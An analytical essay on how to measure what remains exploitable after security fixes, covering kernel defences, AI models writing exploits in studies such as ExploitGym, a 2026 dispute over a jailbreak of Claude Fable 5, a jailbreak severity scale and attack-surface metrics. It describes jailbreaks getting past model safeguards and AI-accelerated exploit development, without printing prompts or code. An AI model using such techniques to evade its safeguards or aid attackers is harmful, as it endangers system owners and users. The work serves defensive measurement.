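Google's threat intelligence staff found the same problem outside the kernel. *Look What You Made Us Patch* (Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues, 2026) describes exploits against an image-reading library on Samsung phones. Samsung had compiled the library without control-flow integrity, and a single flaw in it was enough to give attackers access to all the photos and videos on a phone.

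### Patches that leave a variant behind

A patch can fall short even when everyone installs it, because programmers sometimes fix the reported path to an error and miss a closely related path. Security researchers call the remaining flaw a variant. Google (2023) counted 41 zero-days (flaws that attackers exploited before a patch was public) in 2022 and classed 17 of them (41%) as variants of previously reported vulnerabilities. More than 20% of the 41 were variants of zero-days attackers had used in 2020 or 2021. The figures cover browsers, phones and other software as well as kernels. Charrier and colleagues counted 90 zero-days in 2025 but did not report how many were variants.

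The 41% is a share of exploited flaws, so it doesn't measure how often patches fail. Suppose software makers issued 2,000 security patches and 17 of them left a variant that attackers found. Fewer than 1% of the patches would have failed, but those 17 would account for 41% of the zero-days. Attackers can therefore get much of what they need from failed patches even when nearly all patches work.

### What the defences have achieved

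Mitigations have nevertheless permanently ended some techniques, such as making the kernel run code from user memory on machines that ban it. Removing risky features has also worked. Linux 4.20 removed variable-length arrays, whose size the kernel sets at run time, and this eliminated a known way to overflow the stack.

Mitigations have also made attacks harder. Charrier and colleagues report that some attackers on mobile devices now chain three or more flaws to reach their goal, because defences block simpler attacks. Mobile zero-days rose from 9 in 2024 to 15 in 2025, partly because one attack can now require several. Zero-day counts are therefore misleading, since a stronger defence can increase the number of flaws that attackers are known to exploit even if the number of attacks stays the same.

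Browsers accounted for less than 10% of the zero-days exploited in 2025, far below their share in 2021 and 2022. Charrier and colleagues take this as a sign that hardening works, though they think attackers have also become better at hiding. Attackers have also moved some of their effort to other parts of the system. Every escape the team analysed in 2025 from a browser's sandbox (the restricted environment where it runs web pages) went through the operating system or the hardware rather than the sandbox itself.

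Paragon's Graphite spyware targets legitimate applications instead of the kernel, which Maar sees as a possible early success for kernel defenses. But the Samsung case suggests that a spy may only need to attack one application, so the user's data isn't always safe when attackers avoid the kernel.

It is harder to show that fewer attackers can do such work, and that this protects people. Fewer people may well have the skills, but those who do sell access to them. In 2025, for the first time, Google attributed more zero-days to commercial surveillance companies than to traditional state espionage groups, and the surveillance companies supply a growing range of customers.

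### AI agents and defences that work by tedium

Much of the extra work that mitigations create for attackers is skilled human labour, which AI agents can now partly replace. Carlini and colleagues, writing for Anthropic in April 2026, argue that developers may need to reconsider defences that make exploitation "tedious, rather than impossible". A model run at large scale gets through tedious steps quickly. They expect defences that mainly slow attackers down to become considerably weaker against attackers who use models, but hard barriers to remain important.

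In Carlini and colleagues' own tests on Linux, Mythos Preview found many flaws that an outsider could trigger over a network. After several thousand scans it had not managed to exploit any of them, which the researchers credit to the kernel's layered defences. But when it had a user account on the machine, it produced nearly a dozen exploits that combined two to four flaws to gain administrator rights. In another test, the researchers gave it 100 known memory flaws from 2024 and 2025. It picked 40 as potentially exploitable and wrote working exploits for more than half of those. One took half a day and cost under $1,000, although it depends on a network privilege that most hardened machines withhold.

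Carlini and colleagues list KASLR among the hard barriers, along with the rule that memory can't be both writable and executable. The memory rule fits, but KASLR is a doubtful example. Miller and colleagues disregard it for local attackers, all 33 exploits in Hu and colleagues' collection that string together fragments of kernel code can bypass it, and Mythos Preview bypassed it by finding a second flaw that leaked an address. If a model can easily find another flaw like that, KASLR is a source of friction rather than a hard barrier.

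*ExploitGym* provides the most direct comparison. It first ran AI agents with defences off, then turned on standard defences and reran the tasks each agent had solved. For the kernel, these defences were KASLR and restricted access to some kernel code.

| Agent's model | Kernel exploits, defences off | Same tasks, defences on |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 12 | 3 |
| GPT-5.5 | 22 | 8 |

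The defences appear to have stopped 75% of Mythos Preview's kernel exploits and 64% of GPT-5.5's. The true effect may be smaller, because each agent had only one attempt per task, and an agent that solves a task once may fail the next time even if nothing has changed. Rerunning only the successes with the defences on therefore counts some of these ordinary failures as exploits the defences stopped. A second run with the defences still off would have shown how many. The results may also understate what an attacker with more time could achieve, because the agents had two hours per task. In a test with the defences off and a six-hour limit, Mythos Preview kept solving new tasks well after two hours. The companies behind both models have since released stronger ones.

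AI also makes slow deployment more dangerous, because a published patch shows where the flaw is and AI can help attackers exploit it faster. In a 2020 analysis by the security company Mandiant, attackers took a month or more to exploit 16 of 25 known vulnerabilities. In June 2026 Anthropic reported that Mythos Preview had built 8 working exploits from 18 recent Firefox patches. It also built 8 complete exploits that gain higher privileges from 21 Windows kernel patches, according to the security company Sophos. The model produced its first proof of concept for a Windows kernel flaw in 31 minutes, according to Axios' *Anthropic's Mythos can exploit new flaws in hours* (2026). Its first Firefox exploit took under an hour, and The Decoder noted that the corrected browser had shipped 18 days after the patch became public.

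Sophos pointed out that Anthropic got its Firefox result by testing the browser's JavaScript engine by itself, outside the sandbox and other protections that normally surround it. An attacker would need further exploits to take over a user's computer.

Outside evidence supports Anthropic's broader claim about Mythos Preview. Epoch AI, a research group, collected about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks and concluded that the model was a major advance in exploit development. In *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (2026), Cheng, Lucas and colleagues report that it achieved code execution using 21 of 41 flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine, while the next best system managed 2. In May 2026, they expected models of this level to become widely available within 6 to 12 months.

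How much this helps attackers depends partly on the safeguards around the models. The *ExploitGym* researchers had special access to the models with those safeguards off. When they switched OpenAI's standard filters back on for GPT-5.5, the filters blocked every attempt, 88.2% of them before the agent took any action. The researchers used their ordinary prompts for this test and did not try to get around the filters.

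## Deciding what counts as a remaining exploit, and how serious it is

Anyone who measures what a fix leaves open must first decide which results count as successful attacks. Kernel researchers have fairly settled rules. A crash does not count as an exploit, and Google pays its kernel bounties only to people who retrieve a secret flag. AI developers have no equivalent of the flag. In June 2026, a dispute over how serious one finding was led to Claude Fable 5 being taken offline for nearly three weeks.

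### The dispute over Fable 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 on Tuesday 9 June 2026. On Thursday evening Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, told US officials that its researchers had got past the model's safeguards. At least five other companies contacted officials that evening or the next morning, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*. Officials spent hours on Friday trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model, but failed. The White House then put Fable 5 and the less restricted Mythos 5 under export controls that barred all foreign nationals from using them, even inside the United States. Anthropic couldn't check users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned on 1 July with a new classifier.

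Amazon's researchers had prompted Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code demonstrating an exploit. Anthropic then tested weaker models on the same findings. Many, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's own Claude Opus 4.8, could identify the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tested, even the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same exploit demonstration. Anthropic concluded that the technique gave access only to routine defensive work and to none of the abilities that set Mythos 5 apart.

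The government took the finding far more seriously. Sources told Axios that Amazon had reached parts of the Mythos model that posed a national security threat. An official said the administration did not see other models as such threats, because none surpassed the bar Mythos had set. Officials also objected to how Anthropic responded. The Commerce Department acted after the company did not immediately fix the jailbreak and disable access, according to *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), an analysis from the Washington think tank CNAS.

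Some outside experts doubted that this was a jailbreak. Katie Moussouris, chief executive of Luta Security, read the Amazon report after Anthropic shared it. She told Axios that the researchers had found vulnerabilities by asking questions any defender would ask, which Anthropic built the model to answer. *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) reports calls from cybersecurity experts to lift the ban as early as 15 June.

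After the model returned, Anthropic published the rules its cybersecurity classifiers are supposed to follow. They sort requests into four categories:

- Prohibited uses, such as writing ransomware, help attackers far more than defenders. The classifiers should block all of them.
- High-risk dual uses, such as developing exploits, are part of ordinary security work but could do great harm. Fable 5 should block these too, until Anthropic can better confirm who is asking.
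- Low-risk dual uses include finding vulnerabilities that other models can already find. Anthropic wants to allow many of these requests but blocks a large fraction as a safety margin, so that fewer dangerous ones slip through.
- Benign uses, such as debugging, should pass.

Under these rules, most of what Amazon obtained falls inside the safety margin, and Anthropic calls a jailbreak that reaches only this margin "minor". The exploit demonstration is harder to classify, because exploit development is on Anthropic's own high-risk list and the company says it blocks automatic exploit generation. "Routine defensive work" therefore seems a generous description of that one output. Moussouris's objection is also much stronger for the vulnerability finding than for the code.

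Much of the disagreement therefore comes down to which rule for success each side had in mind.

| Rule for success | Does Amazon's finding count? |
|---|---|
| The model answers a request that its classifier is set to block | Yes, by Anthropic's account |
| The model gives help that Anthropic lists as high-risk | Arguably, for the one exploit demonstration |
| The model gives help that other available models cannot | No, according to Anthropic's tests |

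Anthropic's tests on weaker models show that the outputs in Amazon's report were not unique to Fable 5, but they leave open what Fable 5 would have found if someone had used the same technique on much harder code. A government worried about the strongest capabilities behind the classifier would want to know that, while a company defending its safeguards would naturally start with the outputs in the report.

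### What the 99% figure measures

Anthropic trained the new classifier to block the behaviour described in Amazon's report, and says it stops the reported technique more than 99% of the time. When an attempt gets through, the model may give some information, but Anthropic says it isn't detailed enough to help an attacker.

This figure means that the attack success rate for this technique is below 1%. Anthropic's announcement does not give the number of attempts or how much their wording varied, and both affect what the figure means. If exactly 1% of attempts get through and each attempt is independent, an attacker who tries 100 times has a 63% chance of getting at least one answer. If that 1% instead consists of a few phrasings that always work, an attacker who finds one can reuse it every time. The figure does not cover any other technique, including variants of this one that someone might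 design after encountering the new classifier.

The measured effect of the fix also depends on which rule is used. The fix cut this technique's success rate to below 1% if every answer the classifier should have blocked counts as a success. If only help beyond what other models give counts, then by Anthropic's own tests there were no known successes before or after the fix.

The new classifier flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging, though Anthropic did not say how much more often. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Fable 5 is back worldwide after a two-week government ban* notes that users had already complained that the first release was too restrictive. A classifier that blocked every request would block the technique 100% of the time, so the blocking rate means little without the false-alarm rate.

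Anthropic also reports that researchers from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested the safeguards and agree that they are "extraordinarily strong". That verdict covers both the old and the new safeguards, so it doesn't show how much the new classifier added. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* says that CAISI independently verified the 99% figure, but Anthropic's announcement makes only the broader claim. Poireault likewise attributes the verdict to Anthropic.

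### Whether the jailbroken answer is any use

An answer that gets past the safeguards may still be wrong. Many automated graders record only whether the model complied, so they count a vague or mistaken answer the same as a complete and correct one.

*The Jailbreak Tax* (Nikolić, Sun and colleagues, 2025) measured how much jailbreaks reduce the accuracy of a model's answers. Researchers can't easily check whether instructions for something dangerous would work, so the team made models refuse harmless subjects, such as mathematics and biology, where the right answers are known. They then used eight jailbreaks to get past the refusals and scored the answers on five benchmarks. Jailbroken models consistently did worse than the same models answering normally. Every jailbreak got past the refusals of models taught to refuse mathematics, but accuracy fell by as much as 92%.

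A test that counts every non-refusal as a success would have rated all these jailbreaks highly, including those that left the model barely able to do the mathematics. The loss of ability varied, so published success rates can't all be reduced by the same amount. The models date from early 2025 or before, and stronger ones may perform much better on the convoluted prompts that some jailbreaks require.

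Inaccurate answers hinder an attacker less when the attacker can check them. Suppose a jailbroken model writes a working exploit once in ten tries. An attacker with a test machine can run all ten and keep the one that works, so the loss of accuracy only slows the attack. Someone following instructions for a biological experiment may have no quick way to tell a good answer from a bad one, and a mistake could waste weeks. The same drop in accuracy therefore protects less in cybersecurity than in biology.

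### How the severity scale works

In July 2026, Anthropic published an early draft of its Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale, which makes usefulness part of the rating. It developed the scale with partners in Project Glasswing, its programme for giving defenders early access to its strongest models. A rater scores a jailbreak on four axes.

1. **Capability gain** is how far the jailbreak takes attackers beyond the tools they already have. The top score of 4 is for output at the level of a domain expert, or that greatly speeds up experts, with severe consequences if someone misuses it. The score drops if the attacker needs expertise to pick out the few good outputs from many bad ones.
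2. **Breadth** is the number of different targets, tasks or types of attack the same technique works on. A technique that works on only one vulnerability scores 0.
3. **Ease of weaponization** is how little effort and skill it takes to turn a known technique into a working attack.
4. **Discoverability** is how easily an attacker could obtain the technique. A public technique gets the full score. One that takes months of specialist work, or that a trusted reporter keeps confidential, gets 0.

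Capability gain concerns expertise in cybersecurity, while ease of weaponization concerns expertise in using language models. A jailbreak could produce expert-level exploits but require a very skilled prompter.

If capability gain is 0, the rater scores the jailbreak CJS-0 (informational) and stops. Otherwise the rater adds the four scores, and a table converts the sum to low (CJS-1), medium (CJS-2), high (CJS-3) or critical (CJS-4). Anthropic intends each level to be several times more serious than the one below.

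Raters can raise the resulting level if they think the rubric understates the danger, but they can't lower it. Anthropic gives three example reasons for raising it: the jailbreak produced one especially dangerous output, no fix is available soon, or the jailbreak combines with other unfixed problems to create a materially greater risk.

Mitchell (2026), in *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks*, describes Anthropic's examples from the two ends of the scale. A publicly shared prompt that disables safety behaviour across many offensive tasks is rated CJS-4, while a harmless demonstration of a database attack, of the kind found in common tutorials, is rated CJS-0. Amazon's finding would also be CJS-0 if Anthropic's tests of weaker models are enough to show that the technique gives no capability gain. A rater who thought the technique could reach much stronger capabilities would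 not assign CJS-0 on that basis.

### The same output at two dates

Anthropic uses a famous flaw to show how capability gain depends on what else is available. Log4Shell is a flaw in Log4j, a widely used piece of open-source software. It lets attackers run almost any code they want on affected systems, and at one point an estimated 10% of all digital assets were vulnerable, according to IBM's *What is Log4Shell?*

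Suppose someone had jailbroken a model in December 2021 and used it to find Log4Shell. Anthropic assumes that no other tool could have found the flaw then, so the capability gain would have been large. Even if the technique had worked only on this vulnerability and scored 0 for breadth, the rater could still have raised the level because the output was a critical flaw in widely deployed software.

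If someone jailbreaks a present-day model and gets the same output, the capability gain is 0 because every scanner already detects Log4Shell, so the jailbreak is CJS-0. The rating differs from the earlier case only because the baseline has changed.

This is sensible for deciding how urgently to respond, because blocking the answer today would not reduce what attackers can do. It also allows the severity of an unfixed jailbreak to fall without any change to the model or its safeguards. If models as good at writing exploits as Claude Mythos Preview spread as quickly as Cheng and colleagues expected, a jailbreak that unlocks only that level of skill could drop to CJS-0 by mid-2027.

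A moving baseline can therefore hide a growing problem. If several developers release models with similar dangerous capabilities and similar weaknesses, each can correctly say that a jailbreak of its own model adds nothing to what attackers can get from the others. All the ratings would be low, even though attackers could do far more harm than a year earlier. The ratings also depend on which tools the rater treats as widely available. A model that anyone can download clearly belongs in the baseline, but a hosted model behind its own classifiers may not, because an attacker might have to jailbreak it too.

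### What software severity scores measure

Software security has separate scores for how serious a flaw is and how likely attackers are to use it. The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) rates severity from 0 to 10. The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) estimates the probability that attackers will exploit a published flaw within the next 30 days. Resilient Cyber reports that EPSS uses more than 1,400 features, with data from several companies and groups that monitor attacks.

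Log4Shell shows how far these scores can differ from a jailbreak rating. The EPSS figure comes from *Applied*, a worked example of the scoring systems by Risk Based Prioritization.

| Score | What it estimates | Result for Log4Shell |
|---|---|---|
| CVSS | How severe the flaw is | 10 out of 10 |
| EPSS | The chance that attackers exploit it within 30 days | About 98% in February 2024, higher than for 99.998% of published flaws |
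| CJS | What a jailbreak that finds it adds for an attacker | CJS-0 today |

All three can be right at once. Attackers may be very likely to exploit Log4Shell on machines that still have it, even though a jailbroken model that points it out gives them nothing new.

Software defenders learned to assess severity separately from the likelihood of exploitation after years of relying too heavily on CVSS. Resilient Cyber cites research finding that choosing what to fix by CVSS severity alone was no better than choosing at random. The US cybersecurity agency CISA has now replaced CVSS-based repair deadlines for federal agencies with a decision procedure called SSVC. However, FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System* describes an optional threat adjustment that lowers a flaw's CVSS score if nobody is known to have exploited it and no exploit code or instructions are public.

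The CJS scale adds severity and how soon attackers might use a jailbreak into one total. Capability gain and breadth measure severity, while ease of weaponization and discoverability bear on how soon it might be used. None of the four axes records whether attackers are already using the jailbreak, but Anthropic considers this when deciding how to respond. It says it will begin deploying preliminary mitigations immediately for the most severe jailbreaks, such as one that attackers are already using to devastate power grids or banking systems.

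### Adding scores that only give an order

A well-known objection to severity scores that combine rankings arithmetically is that an ordinal scale gives the order of its ranks but not the distances between them. The gap between "easy" and "moderate" may not equal the gap between "moderate" and "hard", but adding the ranks treats the two gaps as equal.

*Towards Improving CVSS* (Spring, Hatleback and colleagues, 2018) criticizes the older CVSS formula for assigning numbers to ranked categories and then multiplying and adding them. Sophos' *Prioritizing patching* sets out the formula for version 3.1. For example, a flaw might expose secret data and be easy to exploit over a network without an account or a user's help. The exploitability part of its score is 8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.85 × 0.85, or about 3.9. The impact part is about 3.6, and the total rounds up to 7.5. The categories justify ranking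 an attack over a network as easier than one that requires touching the machine, but they don't by themselves justify weights of 0.85 and 0.2.

The designers of CVSS version 4.0 instead asked experts to judge whole combinations of ratings. According to the *CVSS v4.0 User Guide* (2023), they sorted about 15 million possible combinations into 270 groups, had experts compare examples from them, and used the comparisons to rank the groups from least to most severe. Experts then decided where in the ranking each severity band should begin, and the designers spread the groups across the scores available in each band. The scores still rest on expert opinion, but no formula had to assume that a point on one axis is worth a point on another.

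The CJS draft does assume this. Suppose one jailbreak scores 4 for capability gain, 0 for breadth, 1 for ease and 0 for discoverability, and another scores 1, 1, 1 and 2. Both total 5, so both get the same initial level. The first gives a skilled attacker expert-level help with a single vulnerability, through a technique almost nobody can obtain. The second gives modest help with a few tasks, through a technique that is fairly easy to find. A developer might reasonably treat these very differently.

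Anthropic calls the scale logarithmic in spirit, which could justify the sum. Adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying the original quantities, and multiplying makes sense here because a jailbreak that works on ten times as many targets might plausibly do ten times the harm. But this justification works only if a point represents roughly the same multiple on every axis. The rubric defines its points in words, and Anthropic has not shown that they meet this condition.

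The draft stops scoring when capability gain is 0, which avoids the worst result of simply adding the scores. Otherwise, a famous prompt that unlocked only tutorial material could earn a high total from breadth, ease and discoverability. But a prompt that scores 1 for capability gain can still earn many points on the other axes. A rater who thinks the total overstates the danger cannot lower the level, because the initial level is a floor.

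That bias is tolerable when deciding which reports to handle first, because missing a serious jailbreak is worse than rushing to handle a minor one. It is more of a problem when measuring what a fix achieved. The levels only rank jailbreaks, so a developer can say that the worst known jailbreak was CJS-4 before a fix and CJS-2 after it, but not that the fix halved the danger. For the same reason, the developer can't average the levels of several jailbreaks to describe the whole system.

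### Later and rival scales

In November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum proposed a CVSS-style system that rates jailbreaks by capability gain, scope and ease of deployment (Ferreira, 2026, *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*). These criteria closely resemble three of the four axes in Anthropic's draft. The forum is an industry-supported non-profit whose members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI (Frontier Model Forum, *The AI Security Landscape*). Anthropic had named Amazon, Google and Microsoft as partners on its own framework, so the forum's proposal adds at least OpenAI and Meta to the companies behind a common approach.

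The security organisation OWASP is developing another scale, the AI Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS), which had reached version 0.8 by mid-2026. It covers AI vulnerabilities in general, such as poisoned training data, but focuses first on AI agents. 0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation Framework (JEF)* scores jailbreak techniques across models, topics and scenarios. None of the CJS axes measures whether a technique works on many companies' models, which would make it a problem for the whole industry. 0DIN has also built its scale into a scanner, described in *JEF Framework Expansion*, that runs more than 450 probes against a model on a schedule, some drawn from the company's bug bounty programme.

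The Resilient Cyber article, written by a founding member of AIVSS, argues that a severity score also needs to reflect where the model is running. The same jailbreak is far more serious in an agent that controls a company's production systems than in a customer service chatbot. CJS rates the technique alone, so a company that builds on Fable 5 would have to make this adjustment itself. The article predicts that most organisations won't bother, since most never adjusted their CVSS scores either.

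The article also questions whether AI companies should control the scale that rates failures of their own products. Gleave's organisation, FAR.AI, tests models for many of the leading developers before release, and Barton-Cooper and Gleave report that the companies listen to its findings but "contest severity" and set their own timetables for fixes. With a published rubric, each side would at least have to say which axis it disagrees about. In the Fable 5 case that would have been capability gain, and to settle it the government and Anthropic would have had to agree on which other models to use for comparison and which tasks to give them.

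## Which attack-surface metrics carry over to models

Nobody can try every attack on a large system, so software researchers often count the opportunities open to an attacker. Several of their metrics can be calculated before and after a fix, which makes them attractive for measuring what remains exploitable. However, some have been badly misleading even for ordinary software, and a language model lacks much of what these metrics count.

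### Counting what a system exposes

Michael Howard of Microsoft proposed the Relative Attack Surface Quotient (RASQ) in 2003 to compare versions of Windows. At the time, people often judged a system's security by counting its known bugs or the public security bulletins that mentioned it. Howard, Pincus and Wing point out in *Measuring Relative Attack Surfaces* that a bug count leaves out undiscovered bugs and treats a trivial bug like a serious one. A bulletin count ignores how the owner has set up the machine.

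Howard instead counted 17 types of feature that attackers tend to use, and Pincus and Wing added three more. The list includes open network sockets, where a program listens for connections, as well as background services, user accounts, files that anyone may change and scripting engines in the browser and email program. Every instance of each type has a weight, and the quotient is the sum of the weights:

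RASQ = Σ (over types) Σ (over instances of that type) weight of the instance

An open socket has a weight of 1.0. A service has a weight of 0.4, plus 0.8 if it runs by default and 0.9 if it runs with administrator rights, for a total of 2.1 if both apply.

As a check, Howard and colleagues measured two systems before and after applying Microsoft's security checklists for its web server.

| System, with the web server on | RASQ as installed | RASQ after the checklist |
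|---|---|---|
| Windows NT 4.0 | 598.3 | 395.4 |
| Windows 2000 | 342.2 | 305.1 |

The scores fell by 34% and 11%. Howard and colleagues note that systems set up this way escaped Code Red, a worm that spread through the web server. But the hardened NT 4.0 system still scores worse than Windows 2000 as installed, so anyone who relied on the totals would have picked the machine that Code Red could infect.

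Howard and colleagues warn against reading much into the total score, because adding services to accounts or sockets doesn't "type check". A system with many services and no weak file permissions can get the same total as one with no services and many weak file permissions, although the two need different defences. They recommend comparing one class at a time, on versions of the same system. They also point out that a low score applies to a particular configuration, and the owner can raise it by switching features on.

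### Weighing damage against effort

Pratyusa Manadhata and Jeannette Wing developed the idea further in *An Attack Surface Metric*, published in 2011. They keep three separate totals, for methods (functions that exchange data with the outside), channels and data items such as files. Each item adds a ratio to its total:

contribution of an item = damage potential ÷ attacker effort

The analyst estimates a method's damage potential from the privileges it runs with, and an attacker's effort from the access rights needed to call it. Suppose administrator privileges score 5 for damage potential, and effort scores 1 for a method anyone can call and 4 for one only administrators can call. A method that runs with administrator privileges then adds 5 to the attack surface if anyone can call it (5 ÷ 1) and 1.25 if only administrators can (5 ÷ 4).

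Because the three totals stay separate, one mail server can score worse than another on methods but better on channels, and the metric doesn't rank them overall. This is less convenient than a single score, but it avoids adding unlike quantities. Calculating the ratio still involves doing arithmetic on rankings, as the CVSS formula did.

### Measuring the code an attacker can reach

A single open channel may lead to a hundred lines of code or a million. In *Attack Surface Metrics and Automated Compile-Time OS Kernel Tailoring*, Kurmus, Tartler and colleagues (2013) measured the code behind the entry points. They start with a call graph, which maps every function in the kernel to the functions it calls. They then describe the attacker with two lists: entry functions, which the attacker can call directly, and barrier functions, which stop the attacker from going further, for example by checking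 for administrator rights.

The attack surface is every function that an attacker can reach by following calls from an entry function without passing through a barrier. To score it, Kurmus and colleagues add up a value for each reachable function:

AS1 = Σ (over reachable functions f) μ(f)

The value μ(f) can be the function's number of lines or its complexity. It can also be 1 if the function had a published vulnerability in the previous seven years and 0 otherwise. A second metric, AS2, adds up the squared difference in μ between each pair of functions where one calls the other.

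Kurmus and colleagues used these metrics to test a way of shrinking the Linux kernel. They recorded which parts of the kernel two machines used in normal work, then built each machine a kernel with only the features it needed. One machine was a web server and the other was a workstation that shared files over a network. About ten minutes of recording was enough for the web server. The table shows the attack surface for an attacker who controls an ordinary program on the machine.

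| Reachable by the attacker | Web server, before and after | Workstation, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Functions | 92,244 → 15,575 | 96,064 → 21,561 |
| Lines of code | 2,403,022 → 425,361 | 2,465,202 → 550,669 |
| Functions with a past vulnerability | 485 → 203 | 524 → 276 |

Reachable code fell by about 80% on both machines, but reachable functions with a past vulnerability fell by less than 60% on the server and 47% on the workstation. Kurmus and colleagues put the reductions across all their measures at roughly 50% to 85%. They suspect that the vulnerability count understates the benefit, because people audit heavily used code more closely and report more of its flaws. That is plausible, since earlier studies found more bugs in drivers, many of which are rarely used. Still, an attacker needs only one exploitable flaw, and the smaller server kernel kept 203 functions with a past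 vulnerability.

The metric is most useful for choosing between defences. Instead of removing features, developers can isolate the kernel's optional modules so that a flaw in one can't spread. Kurmus and colleagues calculated that perfect isolation would leave about 2.06 million reachable lines, almost five times as many as in the tailored server kernel. Adding perfect isolation to that kernel would remove only another 1%.

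These reductions are also more reliable than most percentages in this field, because code that is missing from a kernel cannot run. The researchers cite a much-publicised 2010 flaw in a rarely used type of network socket, which could not have affected the tailored workstation kernel because that kernel didn't contain the code.

### How a 99% reduction can leave an attack intact

Control-flow integrity leaves all the code in place and restricts which parts of it a program can jump to. Zhang and Sekar (2013), in *Control Flow Integrity for COTS Binaries*, proposed measuring its strength by average indirect target reduction (AIR). An indirect jump is one whose destination the program works out as it runs. For each such jump, the analyst calculates the share of possible destinations that the defence removes, and AIR is the average over all the jumps:

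AIR = (1/n) Σ (1 − Tⱼ/S)

Here n is the number of indirect jumps, Tⱼ is the number of destinations that jump j may still use, and S is the number it could use without the defence.

The scores are high partly because S is large. Zhang and Sekar assume that an unprotected program could jump to any byte of its code. Requiring jumps to land at the start of an instruction already scores 79.27%, and requiring them to land at the start of a 32-byte block scores 96.04%. The more serious designs that Zhang and Sekar compared all score between 98.86% and 99.13%.

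In *Control-Flow Bending*, Carlini, Barresi and colleagues (2015) tested how much protection such a score implies. They wrote a very small program with a realistic memory flaw and applied a policy stricter than several published ones. They also counted gadgets, the short fragments of existing code that attackers string together when they can't inject their own.

| | No defence | With control-flow integrity | Reduction |
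|---|---|---|---|
| Possible jump destinations | 1,850,580 | 19,611 | 99.06% (AIR) |
| Gadgets | 128,929 | 1,462 | 98.86% |

Five of the remaining 1,462 gadgets were enough to achieve every goal the researchers had set, from leaking the program's memory to running any code with all the program's permissions.

The percentage of gadgets a defence removes does not by itself show how likely an attack is to remain possible, because an attacker needs only a few gadgets and many different ones can do the same job. Suppose an attack involves five jobs and a defence removes 99% of all gadgets at random. If any of 300 gadgets could do a given job, the chance that at least one of them survives is 1 − 0.99^300, or about 95%, and the chance that all five jobs remain possible is about 78%. If only 20 gadgets could do each job, the chance for all five falls to about 0.02%.

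A large percentage reduction can also leave many destinations in a large program. Carlini, Barresi and colleagues calculate that a 99% reduction in a program with 10 megabytes of code leaves about 100,000. An average can also hide one jump that has far too many destinations when thousands of others are well restricted. Four years later, *Analyzing Control Flow Integrity with LLVM-CFI* (2019) still criticised existing tools for reporting averages at best and not counting the destinations left at each jump.

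These results are stronger evidence against the metric than against the defence. Control-flow integrity stopped most of the relevant kernel exploits in Hu and colleagues' collection. Carlini, Barresi and colleagues found that it made a known flaw in the Apache web server unexploitable. But even an ideal version, which permits only the jumps a program makes in normal use, left powerful attacks possible on five of the six real programs they examined.

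"Control-Flow Bending" questions whether any single number can capture how well control-flow integrity works, and proposes a simple trial called the Basic Exploitation Test. The evaluator applies the defence to a minimal program with a realistic flaw, chooses an attacker's goal and tries to reach it. If the attack works, the defence is inadequate, because larger programs give attackers more to work with. If the attack fails, the evaluator has ruled out only the most obvious weaknesses.

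### When removing code creates new openings

Debloating tools remove program features that the user doesn't need, much as Kurmus and colleagues did for the kernel. Researchers often cited a fall in the number of gadgets as evidence that the smaller program was safer. Brown and Pande (2019) checked this in *Is Less Really More?* on 21 reduced versions of 13 programs, made with two tools.

The number of gadgets fell in all 21 versions, by 2% to 84%. But in every version, about a third or more of the remaining gadgets were new. Brown and Pande report that new gadgets were the majority in 12 versions, though their detailed table supports only 10.

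The new gadgets appear because removing source code changes how the compiler handles the rest. The compiler may merge blocks of code or reorder instructions. An x86 processor can also start reading in the middle of an instruction, so a small change can produce unintended instruction sequences.

Brown and Pande therefore listed the basic operations an attacker needs, such as adding numbers or loading a value, and counted how many of them at least one remaining gadget could perform. In four of the 21 versions, the number of operations the gadgets could perform rose on at least one of the three lists, even though the number of gadgets fell.

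On chown, a small utility that changes a file's owner, one tool removed 65% of the gadgets and the other removed 26%. Gadgets in the original program could perform 3 of the 11 operations on the list for practical exploits. That number stayed at 3 after the first tool ran but rose to 5 after the second. However, the second tool did better at removing easily usable gadgets of two out of three types, so neither tool was clearly superior.

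The one consistent benefit of debloating was that it changed or moved the remaining gadgets, all of them in 19 of the 21 versions and at least 99.5% in the other two. An exploit written for the original program would therefore almost certainly fail until the attacker rebuilt it, so these changes protect far better against replayed attacks than against adaptive ones.

*A Broad Comparative Evaluation of Software Debloating Tools* (2023) later tested ten tools and reached a similar result. The only consistent and significant improvements were in program size and the number of gadgets that had moved or changed. The evaluation covered only code-reuse measures because other security gains were too hard to quantify.

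Retraining a safety classifier could have a similar side effect, because new training examples can shift the classifier's boundary in places the developer didn't consider. Suppose the old version blocked 900 of 1,000 test attacks and the new version blocks 950. The new version may block 50 more attacks and let through nothing new, or it may block 80 attacks that used to succeed and let through 30 that used to fail. Only comparing results for individual attacks would show which happened.

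### What a developer can count around a model

A deployed model sits inside ordinary software, where Howard's approach works well. A developer can list four kinds of exposure:

- access points to the model
- tools the model can use, such as web search, code execution or email
- types of input it accepts, such as text, images, audio and files
- products that run the model without one or more of its safeguards

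Removing one of these items also removes every attack that depends on it. As with Windows, the counts are more useful separately than as a total. The list is often more useful than the counts, since an attacker needs only one unguarded access point.

Manadhata and Wing's ratio of damage potential to effort needs more adjustment. Developers can rank access rights, for example by whether a product is open to anyone, to paying customers or only to vetted organisations. They can also rank tools by the damage they could do. But the damage from a text answer depends on what the user asks for, so the same channel can carry both a recipe and a working exploit. Access rights also cover only part of the effort. Someone with an account still needs a jailbreak, and how hard that is to find depends on the safeguards.

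Dividing damage by effort can also give the same ratio to a highly capable model open only to vetted organisations and a modest model open to everyone. But an attacker who steals a vetted organisation's account avoids most of the effort of misusing the first model, while the theft makes no difference to the second.

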